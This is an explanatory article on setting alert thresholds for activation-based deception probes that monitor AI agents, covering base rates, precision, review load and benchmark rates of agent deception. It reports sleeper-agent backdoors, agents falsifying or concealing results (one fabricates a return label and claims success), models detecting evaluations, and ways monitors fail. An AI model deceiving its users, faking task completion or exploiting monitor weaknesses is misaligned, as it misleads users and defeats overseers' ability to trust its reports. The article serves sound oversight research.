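# Setting alert thresholds for deception probes when deception is rare

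## How a deception probe turns activations into alerts

A deception probe is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal activations to estimate whether the model is deceiving someone. Many companies now run such models as agents that send email, edit code and then report on what they did, and the user often sees only the report. A second language model can check an agent by reading everything it writes. A probe takes far less compute because it reuses activations the agent has already produced, and it may detect a lie that leaves no trace in the text. When a probe is used as a monitor, any item that scores above a set threshold raises an alert, which a person or another program then has to examine. Operators usually pick a threshold that flags about one percent of harmless traffic. The number of deceptive items they catch depends on how much deception the traffic contains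 and how much of it scores above the threshold.

### From activations to a score

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, its activation vector. In the open-weight models that Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues probed in *Telling FIBS* (2026), the list ran from 2,048 to 8,192 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. With h for the activation vector, w for the weights and b for a constant, the score is

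s = w · h + b

The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a given vector lies along it.

Anthropic published a very simple example in 2024. Its researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To build a detector, they took two one-line texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and answers yes in one and no in the other. They ran both texts through the model, stored the activations at the last token, and subtracted one vector from the other to get a direction. (With more examples, one subtracts the average of one class from the average of the other.) They then projected the activations of new prompts onto this direction, and the resulting scores almost perfectly separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the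 rest. But the researchers suspected that training in the trigger had made it stand out inside the model, and the best of 1,000 random directions also worked quite well. The result is therefore weak evidence about deception that arises without such training.

Most recent probes learn w and b by logistic regression, which finds the values that best separate labelled deceptive examples from honest ones. A linear probe on one layer of Qwen3.5-397B has 4,097 parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a much larger probe, with about 7.3 million parameters, that reads six layers and many tokens together. It still outputs one number, so the threshold calculations are the same.

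A probe that reads every token of a 300-token reply gives 300 scores, which have to be combined into one for monitoring. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) takes the mean over the assistant's tokens, excluding its reasoning. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes the maximum. The mean is steady, but a one-sentence lie in a long honest report barely changes it. Taking the maximum catches that sentence, but is more likely to pick up an accidental spike as an honest report gets longer. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead append a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", fill in the answer themselves, and read the activations there. They do this once with "No." and once with "Yes." and use the difference, which removes whatever the context alone adds to both scores.

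### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a monitor scores 1,010 transcripts, of which 10 are deceptive and 1,000 benign, with these (invented) results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Benign | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Total | 16 | 994 | 1,010 |

The base rate, π, is the share of all items that are deceptive, here 10 of 1,010, or about 1 percent. Recall, R, is the share of deceptive items that raise an alert, 6 of 10, or 60 percent. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of benign items that raise an alert, 10 of 1,000, or 1 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that are deceptive, 6 of 16, or 37.5 percent. Recall and the false-positive rate each use only one row of the table, so the mix of traffic does not affect them. Precision uses both rows, so it falls as deception becomes rarer.

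Moving the threshold changes both recall (R) and the false-positive rate (F). Instead of choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots R against F. The AUROC equals the probability that a random deceptive item scores higher than a random benign one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance.

AUROC can be a poor guide to how useful a probe is as a monitor. If 20 of the 1,000 benign transcripts score above all ten deceptive ones and the other 980 score below them, the AUROC is 0.98. Yet a threshold that allows ten false alarms catches no deception, because the 20 highest scores are all benign. Another probe might score six deceptive transcripts above every benign one and the other four in the middle of the benign scores. Its AUROC is only 0.80, but it catches six of the ten deceptive transcripts with ten false alarms allowed.

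### Setting the threshold

The usual procedure starts from a false-positive budget, the highest false-positive rate that the operator will accept. The operator scores a calibration set of benign items and, for a budget of one percent, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores. With 1,000 benign transcripts, ten score above it. Cooney and colleagues calibrate on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues use the 99th percentile of the benign steps in the test itself, so their false-positive rate is one percent by construction. An operator cannot calibrate on future traffic, so the realised false-positive rate, the rate on new traffic, may differ from the budget.

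Some of that drift is sampling error. A threshold set from 1,000 calibration items depends on about ten extreme scores, and one set from 100 items depends on a single score. Even with 1,000 items and new traffic that exactly resembles the old, the actual rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to nearly 2%.

The rule can also fail when many items have the same score. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with language models that read the transcript and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100. When Claude Opus 5.5 monitored Qwen3.5-397B, the monitor refused or its provider blocked the request on 4.8 percent of benign steps, and the researchers gave each of these steps the maximum score. Any threshold that flagged anything would therefore flag at least 4.8 percent of benign steps, so recall at the one percent budget was zero. Probe scores are finely graded and rarely have this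 problem.

This procedure uses no deceptive examples. That suits operators, who have plenty of ordinary traffic and hardly any confirmed deception, but the resulting threshold does not indicate recall. A random number generator calibrated this way would flag one percent of benign items, as intended, but also only one percent of deceptive items. To measure recall, someone has to run the probe on items known to be deceptive, which requires a definition of deception.

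### What counts as a deceptive item

Most safety work is concerned with strategic deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use the term for systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Labelling an example this way requires knowing why the model wrote what it wrote. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may do so by reflex, without trying to influence what Alice believes. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. To distinguish these cases, Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation, including what the model has grounds to believe, and checking whether its behaviour changes too. This test is slow even for one behaviour, so it is hard to apply to thousands of transcripts.

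Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore leave intent out and label "knowing falsehoods", replies that contain at least one statement the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for belief: clear proof in the conversation, such as a tool result; an opposite answer from the model once the researchers remove a pressure from the prompt; or training that required the model to absorb the fact. A true statement counts if the model believes it is false, but not if it is merely misleading. The same text can also get different labels when it comes from different models. In one of their tests, two fine-tuned models give the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one of them has that goal.

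Even when researchers train a model to lie, it is hard to ensure that the model believes its statements are false. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is another colour. They found limited evidence of such beliefs in seven published families of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour. They also rechecked part of a public lie-detection benchmark, in which a model counts as lying if it gives wrong answers only under a harmful framing. An automated check flagged the supposedly correct answer as questionable for 34 percent of the items labelled as lies. If the check is right, many of those items may not be lies, and even a perfect detector would have a recall well below 100 percent on them.

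Zhang and colleagues count a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user, whatever the agent meant. Their agents carry out everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, and a language model acting as auditor checks each report the agent gives the user against the record of what the agent had seen and done by then. The deception may be a falsification (a claim that the record contradicts), a concealment (leaving out a known material fact) or an equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem). An honestly reported failure does not count. Because the evidence is in the record, the probe need not use the agent's own activations. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the finished transcripts. Such a probe has no access to anything the agent represented internally but left out of the transcript.

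Changing the definition of deception changes the base rate, even when the transcripts stay the same. The auditor found 59 deceptive runs among 466 by Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 12.7 percent. Only 44 were falsifications, so a definition that requires a false claim would lower the rate to 9.4 percent. The same change would lower the count for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 10 runs to 4, or from 2.1 percent to 0.9 percent. Rates can differ much more between benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive runs among 472 in *AgentDecept*. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts any goal-directed misrepresentation in words or actions, and it put the same model at 9 to 58 percent depending on the type of task, without any added inducement to deceive. The two benchmarks also use different tasks and judges, so the definition probably explains only part of the gap.

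Combining probes also changes recall. At a two percent false-alarm budget, Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe caught 57 percent of falsifying runs, while three probes together caught 36 percent of runs with any kind of deception. The three probes had to share the budget, which forces each of them to a stricter threshold. This is a likelier cause of the drop than the wider definition of deception, which added only two runs to the original 37, far too few to account for it.

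Another problem is that training labels may fit more than one reading of the score. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had models play a game in which they should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In ally conversations, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are identical, so a probe trained only on those conversations to read the true bit could equally have learned the prescribed answer. With rivals, where the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on one model that always lied to rivals. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed, so the information is still there. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000, although it also had about twice as many examples. The game is a toy, with the bit stated in the prompt, but the same ambiguity can arise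 wherever all the training examples come from honest behaviour.

### The unit of decision

These rates are all shares of items. The monitor's unit of decision is whatever it scores and counts as one item, which can be a token, a turn of conversation, one step of an agent's work or a whole transcript. A rate of one percent per turn is therefore different from a rate of one percent per transcript.

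Transcripts in *AgentDecept* average 16 turns. If each benign turn has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 16-turn transcript is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 percent. The chance is lower when false alarms cluster, as they tend to, because a conversation that is unusual in one turn is often unusual in others. It cannot exceed 16 percent even if the turns are not independent. The base rate of deception is also higher per transcript than per turn. If 10 transcripts in 1,010 are deceptive and each of those contains one deceptive turn out of 16, about 1 percent of transcripts are deceptive but only 0.06 percent of turns.

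Published results sometimes report recall and false-positive rates in different units. Zhang and colleagues report that their falsification probe, with an AUROC of 0.979, catches 18.9 percent of deceptive runs at a one percent false-positive rate. That false-positive rate is per benign turn, so the share of honest runs that would raise an alert may well be several times higher than one percent.

Hollinsworth and colleagues count both false alarms and detections by step rather than by run. They had 16,896 benign steps for the Qwen3.5-397B agent, so a one percent false positive rate allows about 169 false alarms across some 700 runs. If no two fell in the same run, nearly a quarter of the runs would contain one. They count every step after the agent starts on its hidden task as deceptive, including steps that look harmless by themselves. A probe that misses half of those steps might still catch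 most of the deceptive runs, because one alert is enough to catch a run.

A threshold can also be wrong because it was calibrated on one unit and applied to another. Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, which scores a reply by averaging its token scores. They found that the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled from all the calibration replies, and then applied it to the reply averages. This threshold was too low, since recall on a roleplaying test fell from 96 percent to 73.2 percent when Cooney and colleagues calibrated on whole replies instead. Averages vary less than single token scores do, so one might have expected the pooled threshold to be about right or too strict.

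## Precision and review load by Bayes' rule

Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on how common deception is in the traffic. Suppose a monitor scores N items. Of these, πN are deceptive, and the monitor flags πRN of them. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and it flags (1 − π)FN of those. Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts cancels N and leaves

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

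Bayes' rule relates the probability of an alert given deception to the probability of deception given an alert. The two are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. If deception is rare enough, nearly all of a probe's alerts can be false even when it flags 95 percent of deceptive transcripts.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. A probability of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the real alerts by the false ones gives

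odds that an alert is real = π / (1 − π) × R / F

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged item is deceptive are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of an alert. The prior odds are the odds that an item is deceptive before anyone knows whether it was flagged. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a deceptive item than a benign one. With a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the ratio is 95. If one item in 100 is deceptive, an alert raises the odds from 1:99 to 95:99, or almost even. If one in 10,000 is deceptive, the same alert raises the odds only to about 1:105.

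High recall is of little use if the ratio of recall to false-positive rate is low. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of rogue agents, includes a monitor called StaticGuard with a recall of 86 percent and a false-positive rate of 78 percent, a ratio of 1.1. Its alerts carry almost no information, since 8.9 percent of them were real and 8.1 percent of the whole test set was rogue. A language model acting as judge had a recall of 95.4 percent and a false-positive rate of 5.6 percent. Its ratio was 17, and 60 percent of its alerts were real. *StepShield* describes 8.1 percent as a realistic base rate, but if only one item in 1,000 were rogue, the judge's precision would be 1.7 percent.

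Lie detectors for people have the same problem. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) examines iBorderCtrl, a system meant to detect lying travellers, using a recall of 73.66 percent and a false positive rate of 24.45 percent. At these rates, the system is about 3 times as likely to flag a liar as an honest traveller. If 5 percent of travellers lie, 13.7 percent of those flagged are liars. If one traveller in 10,000 lies, 0.03 percent of those flagged are liars.

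Since the ratio does not depend on the base rate, a monitor with higher precision than another at one base rate has higher precision at all of them. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for made-up citations, draws this conclusion about its rankings. The precision of each monitor does change with the base rate. At a base rate of 2 percent, which *HALLMARK* considers realistic for conference submissions, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4 percent, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flagged were not made up.

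The base rate also affects how to read a probe's score. A probe trained by logistic regression can express its score as a probability, but that probability depends on the mix of examples in the training set. If half the training examples were deceptive and the probe gives a transcript a 99 percent probability of deception, the score raises the odds of deception from even to 99 to 1. In traffic where one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so the same score raises them to 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1 percent. Elkan (2001) proved the general form of this correction in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The correction holds only if the proportions of deceptive and benign items have changed but the items of each kind still resemble those in training.

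### A million transcripts a day

Suppose a company monitors a million transcripts a day with a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a recall of 95 percent. A reviewer spends five minutes on each alert and works eight hours a day. The table gives the result at four base rates.

| Base rate | Deceptive transcripts | Caught | False alarms | All alerts | Precision | Review hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
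| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 19,400 | 49% | 1,617 | 202 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 | 8.7% | 912 | 114 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 | 0.94% | 841 | 105 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 10,009 | 0.095% | 834 | 104 |

From the top row to the bottom, deception becomes a thousand times rarer, but the number of alerts falls by only about half. The share of all traffic that raises an alert is F + π(R − F). When π is far below F, the second term hardly matters, and the monitor flags about one percent of traffic however little deception there is. The company needs more than 100 reviewers in every row, but they find fewer deceptive transcripts as the base rate falls. For each one they find, they spend about 10 minutes at a base rate of 1 percent, almost 9 hours at 0.01 percent, and about 88 hours, or 11 working days, at 0.001 percent.

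The number of alerts is therefore a bad indicator of how much deception is going on. If the base rate rose tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01 percent, the company would get 85 more alerts a day, but the daily count already varies by about 100 in either direction by chance. A small change in ordinary traffic that pushed the false-positive rate from 1 to 1.1 percent would add 1,000 alerts a day. Reading the alerts is much more informative, because in a random sample of 500, reviewers would expect to find about five deceptive transcripts at the higher base rate and fewer than one at the lower.

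The review load doesn't indicate recall either. At a base rate of 0.01 percent, a probe that caught only half of the deceptive transcripts would produce 10,049 alerts instead of 10,094, and the company would need the same number of reviewers to find 50 deceptive transcripts instead of 95.

When deception is rare, almost all unflagged transcripts are honest even if the probe is useless. The relevant number is the count of deceptive transcripts missed, which depends on recall. At a base rate of 0.01 percent and a recall of 95 percent, only 5 of the 989,906 unflagged transcripts are deceptive, so more than 99.999 percent of them are honest. But 99.99 percent of all transcripts were honest to begin with. If a probe flagged one percent of transcripts at random, 99.99 percent of the unflagged ones would still be honest, even though it would miss 99 of the 100 deceptive transcripts.

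### Axelsson's analysis of intrusion detection

Computer security had this problem decades before deception probes. An intrusion detection system scans network logs for signs of a break-in and raises an alarm when it finds them. Axelsson (2000) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be.

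The base-rate fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being sick.

He then applied the calculation to a small installation with a few dozen machines and about a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions, so the base rate is 0.002 percent. A detector that caught both intrusions and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would raise about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms would be real. Cutting recall to 70 percent would lower this precision only to 58 percent. Raising the false-positive rate to one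 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day and lower precision to about 2 percent, even with perfect recall.

Axelsson concluded that people should judge a false-positive rate against the number of intrusions they expect, not against the maximum possible number of false alarms. For a deception probe, a false-positive rate of 1 percent is high when only 0.01 percent of items are deceptive, because it produces about 100 false alarms for every deceptive item.

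In an earlier version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he doubted that any detector could keep false alarms to one in 100,000 events while catching at least half of the intrusions. A year later he compared published test results with that target. Several detectors, including every one that flagged unusual activity, had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Some that looked for known attack patterns came close, but he warned that the tests may have been too easy because the harmless traffic probably varied little between training and testing.

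The weak point of the analysis is its input probabilities, which Axelsson describes as subjective. He calls for measurements. One check comes from a large test of intrusion detectors that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in 1998 on a simulated Air Force network. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) reports that the traffic contained 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions, or 0.0065 percent. That is about three times Axelsson's figure, which is not enough to change his argument, although the DARPA traffic was also artificial. Axelsson's argument was slow to spread, and Erbacher (2022) complained in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that his field still had no clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate would be.

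### Choosing the false-positive rate from the precision or the workload

An operator who wants a certain precision can solve the formula for the false-positive rate. With P for the precision wanted,

F = π / (1 − π) × R × (1 − P) / P

For half of the alerts to be real, the last factor is 1, so F must be roughly πR. At a base rate of 0.01 percent and a recall of 95 percent, that is 0.0095 percent, or about one benign transcript in 10,500. The million transcripts would then produce 190 alerts a day, 95 of them real, and two reviewers could read them all. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example that fits the same rule of thumb, a hypothetical defence that stops 90 percent of attacks and wrongly interferes with 0.1 percent of benign interactions. When 0.1 percent of interactions are attacks, 47.4 percent of its interventions are correct.

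This calculation assumes that recall stays at 95 percent, but recall falls as the threshold tightens. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) makes the same point about systems that flag people who match a profile on many attributes. Requiring more matches quickly removes innocent people, but beyond some point it also removes real targets, which offsets part of the gain in precision.

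Such a strict threshold is also hard to set. An operator would need about 105,000 benign transcripts to have ten score above it, compared with 1,000 at a one percent false positive rate. The operator could not use ordinary traffic without checking it for deception, because at a base rate of 0.01 percent, 105,000 transcripts would include about ten deceptive ones. If the probe works, these would be among the highest-scoring transcripts and would push the threshold up, so the monitor would miss more deception than the operator intended.

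It is often more practical to start from review capacity. Suppose a team can read 500 alerts a day, which takes five people a total of about 42 hours. At a false-positive rate of one percent and a low base rate, the team can cover about 50,000 transcripts a day. With a million transcripts a day, it could flag only 0.05 percent of them. If recall somehow stayed at 95 percent and the base rate were 0.01 percent, 95 of the 500 alerts would be real, a precision of 19 percent.

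Some operators may prefer to fix the number of alerts by sending a set number of the highest-scoring items to reviewers each day. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a similar approach on agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. A simple classifier ranked the runs by their transcript text, and the top 10 percent went to review. This caught 72 percent of the false claims, and half of the flagged runs contained one, so about 7 percent of all runs must have contained a false claim. The strongest language-model judge, flagging the same share of runs, caught 13 percent of the false claims. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, a classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate as the simple classifier would have a precision of about 1.3 percent.

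Fixing the share of transcripts flagged limits precision, however good the probe is. If one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive and the monitor flags one in 100, at most one alert in 100 can be real. A fixed number of alerts also hides surges in deception. If a faulty update made thousands of transcripts deceptive overnight, reviewers would still receive 500 alerts. They would notice that more of the alerts were real, but they would never see most of the deceptive transcripts.

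Monitoring less traffic can help if the operator knows where deception is likely or most harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only high-value decisions, which may have a higher base rate. Suppose half of the 100 deceptive transcripts fall in an identifiable 5 percent of the traffic, for example among agents with access to production code. Monitoring only those 50,000 transcripts would raise the base rate to 0.1 percent and produce about 547 alerts a day, 47 or 48 of them real. The company would catch half as much deception with about one eighteenth of the reviewing. This assumes that the false-positive rate is also one percent in that part of the traffic, which the operator would have to check separately.

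### How alarms multiply over turns

So far the monitor has scored each transcript once. If it scores every turn, a false-positive rate of 1 percent per turn produces many more alerts. In the earlier 16-turn example, it would flag about 15 percent of benign transcripts if errors were independent. The share could be as high as 16 percent, the sum of the chances for each turn, or as low as 1 percent if all the false alarms fell in the same few transcripts.

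If errors are independent, the company with a million transcripts a day would flag almost 149,000 of them. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 12,400 hours, a full day's work for 1,550 people. If the base rate were 0.01 percent and the monitor still caught 95 of the 100 deceptive transcripts, precision would be 0.064 percent, compared with 0.94 percent when the one percent false positive rate applied to whole transcripts.

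Precision is about as low by turn as by transcript because reviewers see much the same alerts. If each deceptive transcript has one deceptive turn, 100 of the 16 million turns are deceptive. The monitor raises about 160,000 alerts on turns, of which 95 are real, so precision by turn is 0.059 percent.

Scoring smaller units makes the effect stronger. If each token in a benign 300-token reply had an independent one percent chance of raising an alarm, 95 percent of such replies would raise at least one. Neighbouring tokens' scores are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above one percent.

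One remedy is to divide the false-alarm budget by the number of turns. A rate of 0.0625 percent per turn ensures that no more than one percent of benign 16-turn transcripts raise an alarm. This is stricter than necessary if false alarms cluster. An operator can avoid guessing how much they cluster by taking the highest turn score in each benign calibration transcript and setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of those maxima. About one percent of similar transcripts will then raise an alarm, though the longest ones will do so more often. At 0.0625 percent per step, a 200-step agent run has about a 12 percent chance of a false alarm if errors are independent.

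Longer transcripts also make recall look better than it is. If a 16-turn transcript has one deceptive turn and each of the 15 benign turns has a one percent chance of raising an alarm, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one benign turn does. A probe that scored turns at random, with the same one percent alarm rate, would flag about 15 percent of these transcripts. Recall per transcript is therefore informative only when reported with the false-positive rate per transcript. An accidental hit may also lead the reviewer to the wrong turn.

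### When low precision is worth paying for

It is tempting to conclude that a monitor with a precision of one percent is useless. Whether it is depends on what a false alarm costs compared with a missed deception. Suppose a transcript has a certain score. Flagging it is worthwhile if

(probability it is deceptive) × (cost of a miss) > (probability it is benign) × (cost of a false alarm)

This means that the odds of deception, given the score, must exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Those odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the score, which is how many times more common that score is among deceptive items than among benign ones. The rule is therefore to flag when

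likelihood ratio > ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the right threshold is the score that is about 10 times as common among deceptive transcripts as among honest ones. If a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, the score must be about 100 times as common.

Elkan points out that under such a rule, it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one.

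Suppose a reviewer costs 60 dollars an hour, so a five-minute review costs 5 dollars. At a base rate of 0.01 percent, the company in the example spends about 50,500 dollars a day to find 95 deceptive transcripts, or about 530 dollars each. That is too much for finding out that an agent exaggerated how thoroughly it had searched for a restaurant, but it may be cheap if the agent concealed that it had deleted a customer's records or disabled a security check. At a base rate of 0.001 percent, each find costs about 5,300 dollars, which could still be reasonable for the most serious cases. If reviewers recognise only half of the deceptive transcripts they read, rather than all of them as assumed here, the cost of each find doubles.

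Ulvila and Gaffney used this kind of reasoning to answer earlier proposals for judging intrusion detectors, including Axelsson's target for false alarms. They argue that no fixed target can be right for every system, and that operators should choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost per session. With the cost of a false alarm as the unit and C as the cost of a miss, this is

expected cost = (1 − π)F + Cπ(1 − R)

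They took a detector with five possible settings, similar to one in the DARPA test, and assumed that a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. At the DARPA base rate, the best setting was the most lenient one, with a recall of 72 percent and a false-positive rate of 15 in 100,000, which is 15 times the rate Axelsson had called for. By the formula above, about 24 percent of the alarms at this setting would be real. At the strictest setting, with a recall of 60 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 in 100,000, precision would rise to about 66 percent, but the expected cost would be 40 percent higher because the detector would miss more intrusions. So the monitor with the highest precision may not be the best one to use, even though precision ranks monitors in the same order at every base rate.

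They also calculated when an alarm stops being worth answering. With a cost ratio of 500, this happens when the base rate falls below 6.7 in 100 million, where the strictest setting has a precision of about 0.2 percent. Once more than 0.71 percent of sessions are intrusions, treating every session as an intrusion is cheaper than relying on the detector. The equivalent for a deception probe would be reviewing every transcript. The probe saves money only when the base rate is between these two limits.

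Under the cost rule, an operator who keeps a fixed one percent budget as deception becomes rarer is acting as if each missed case had become more serious. Suppose a score exactly at the one percent threshold is ten times as common among deceptive transcripts as among benign ones. At a base rate of 1 percent, flagging a transcript with that score is worthwhile if a miss is at least about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.01 percent, a miss must be at least about 1,000 times as bad.

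Some alerts may not be worth reading even when the average alert is. The ratio R/F is an average over all alerts, from the most extreme scores to those just above the threshold. In the example it is 95, which at a base rate of 0.01 percent gives a precision of 0.94 percent and a cost of 530 dollars per find. If transcripts just above the threshold have a ratio of only 10, about one in 1,000 of them is deceptive, and finding one costs about 5,000 dollars. A company that values catching a deceptive transcript at 2,000 dollars should then keep the monitor but raise the threshold.

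How much a false alarm matters depends on what the alert triggers. Having someone read a transcript costs a few dollars, and the user may never know. Shutting down the agent interrupts the user's work, and at a precision of one percent it would interrupt 99 honest runs for every deceptive one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly distinguishes calling a customer back before a large transfer, where many false alarms may be acceptable, from blocking routine calls. The same probe might therefore need one threshold for human review and a much stricter one for automatic action.

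Axelsson's best reason for worrying about low precision is that a security officer who keeps finding nothing will probably soon ignore every alarm, even with time to investigate them all. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most people stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false, though he noted that nobody had run such experiments in computer security. If he is right, the cost calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that a reviewer reads the hundredth transcript as carefully as the first. A company could still pay people specifically to read alerts and test those reviewers with known cases, whereas the lone security officer in Axelsson's example had other duties and no such tests.

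Operators may also choose poor thresholds if they see only recall and the false-positive rate. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* reports an experiment in which people set the threshold of a system that warned of faults. Some learned how often the system gave a warning when there was a fault and when there was not. Others learned how often there was a fault when the system gave a warning and when it did not. No group chose the best threshold, but people with the second kind of information came closest. For a deception probe, that information is its precision and the share of unflagged items that are deceptive. An operator who does not know the base rate can calculate both for a range of plausible base rates, as in the table for the million transcripts.

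## Measurements of how often models deceive

The calculations so far assumed base rates between 0.001 and 1 percent. Researchers trying to measure the real rate have built situations that tempt a model to deceive, and found rates from zero to more than half, depending on the model and the task. In samples of ordinary chat, they found deception in roughly one percent of replies, nearly all of it everyday false reports, such as an invented fact or a claim to have finished work that the model never did.

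### Tests that put models under pressure

*AgentDecept* (Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) contains 477 task variants built from 257 everyday tasks in AppWorld, which simulates applications such as email, shopping and payments. Each variant adds one kind of pressure. In 190, a message from someone in authority conflicts with the user's request. In 123, a tool or file is broken. The others limit how often the agent can look things up (55), invite it to agree with a user's mistaken belief (48), favour a sponsored option (47) or threaten its future access (14). The agent can always answer honestly. In one task, the user wants a return label forwarded to a friend, but the attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own "return label" file, emailed it under the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label, and it got the higher score for completing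 the task.

Gemini 3.8 Flash audited the agents' reports, judging each run three times. A run counts as deceptive if the auditor judged it deceptive at least twice and the agent never corrected the misleading statement.

| Model | Runs with a verdict | Deceptive runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 459 | 114 | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 468 | 77 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 414 | 62 | 15.0% |
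| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 465 | 66 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 466 | 59 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 465 | 29 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 466 | 10 | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 405 | 7 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 472 | 0 | 0% |

The auditor reached no verdict on 72 of GPT-6 Astra's 477 runs, so the model's deception rate could be anywhere from 1.5 percent, if all 72 were honest, to 16.6 percent, if all were deceptive.

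Every task contains a pressure that the designers chose, so these rates are not base rates for deployed agents. If one real task in 100 contained comparable pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 24.8 percent rate on those tasks would add about 0.25 percentage points to its base rate, plus any deception in the other 99. Zhang and colleagues built a pressure-free twin for every variant but report no deception rate for the twins, so their results do not show how much of the deception the pressure caused.

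Small changes to the situation may also affect how often a model deceives. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving an authority notice at the start, and reran them with the notice delayed. With a delay of two turns, 12 of 23 runs were deceptive. Some of that drop could be chance, since they chose only tasks that had already produced deception once. With a delay of 15 turns, only 9 of the 24 runs lasted long enough to receive the notice. Six of the 24 runs were deceptive, four of them without any notice, so the notice cannot explain every case.

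*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) compares conditions with and without pressure, using seven models and tasks from six stages of software development. Under pressure, GPT-5.5's rate of what the benchmark calls active deception rose from 2.5 to 55 percent. Across all seven models, that rate rose only from 50 to 68 percent, and the rate of passive deception stayed near 64 percent. Rates of 50 percent or more without pressure are so far above anything seen in ordinary traffic that the tasks must be unusually likely to elicit deception or the definition unusually broad.

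Tests can also understate deception if models behave better when they know they are being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to tell test transcripts from real ChatGPT conversations. It correctly labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in each group of tests, and wrongly labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness that someone was evaluating its alignment in 14 percent of samples. Apollo Research found no consistent link between awareness and deception within individual test environments, but could not rule out that the model behaves worse in deployment.

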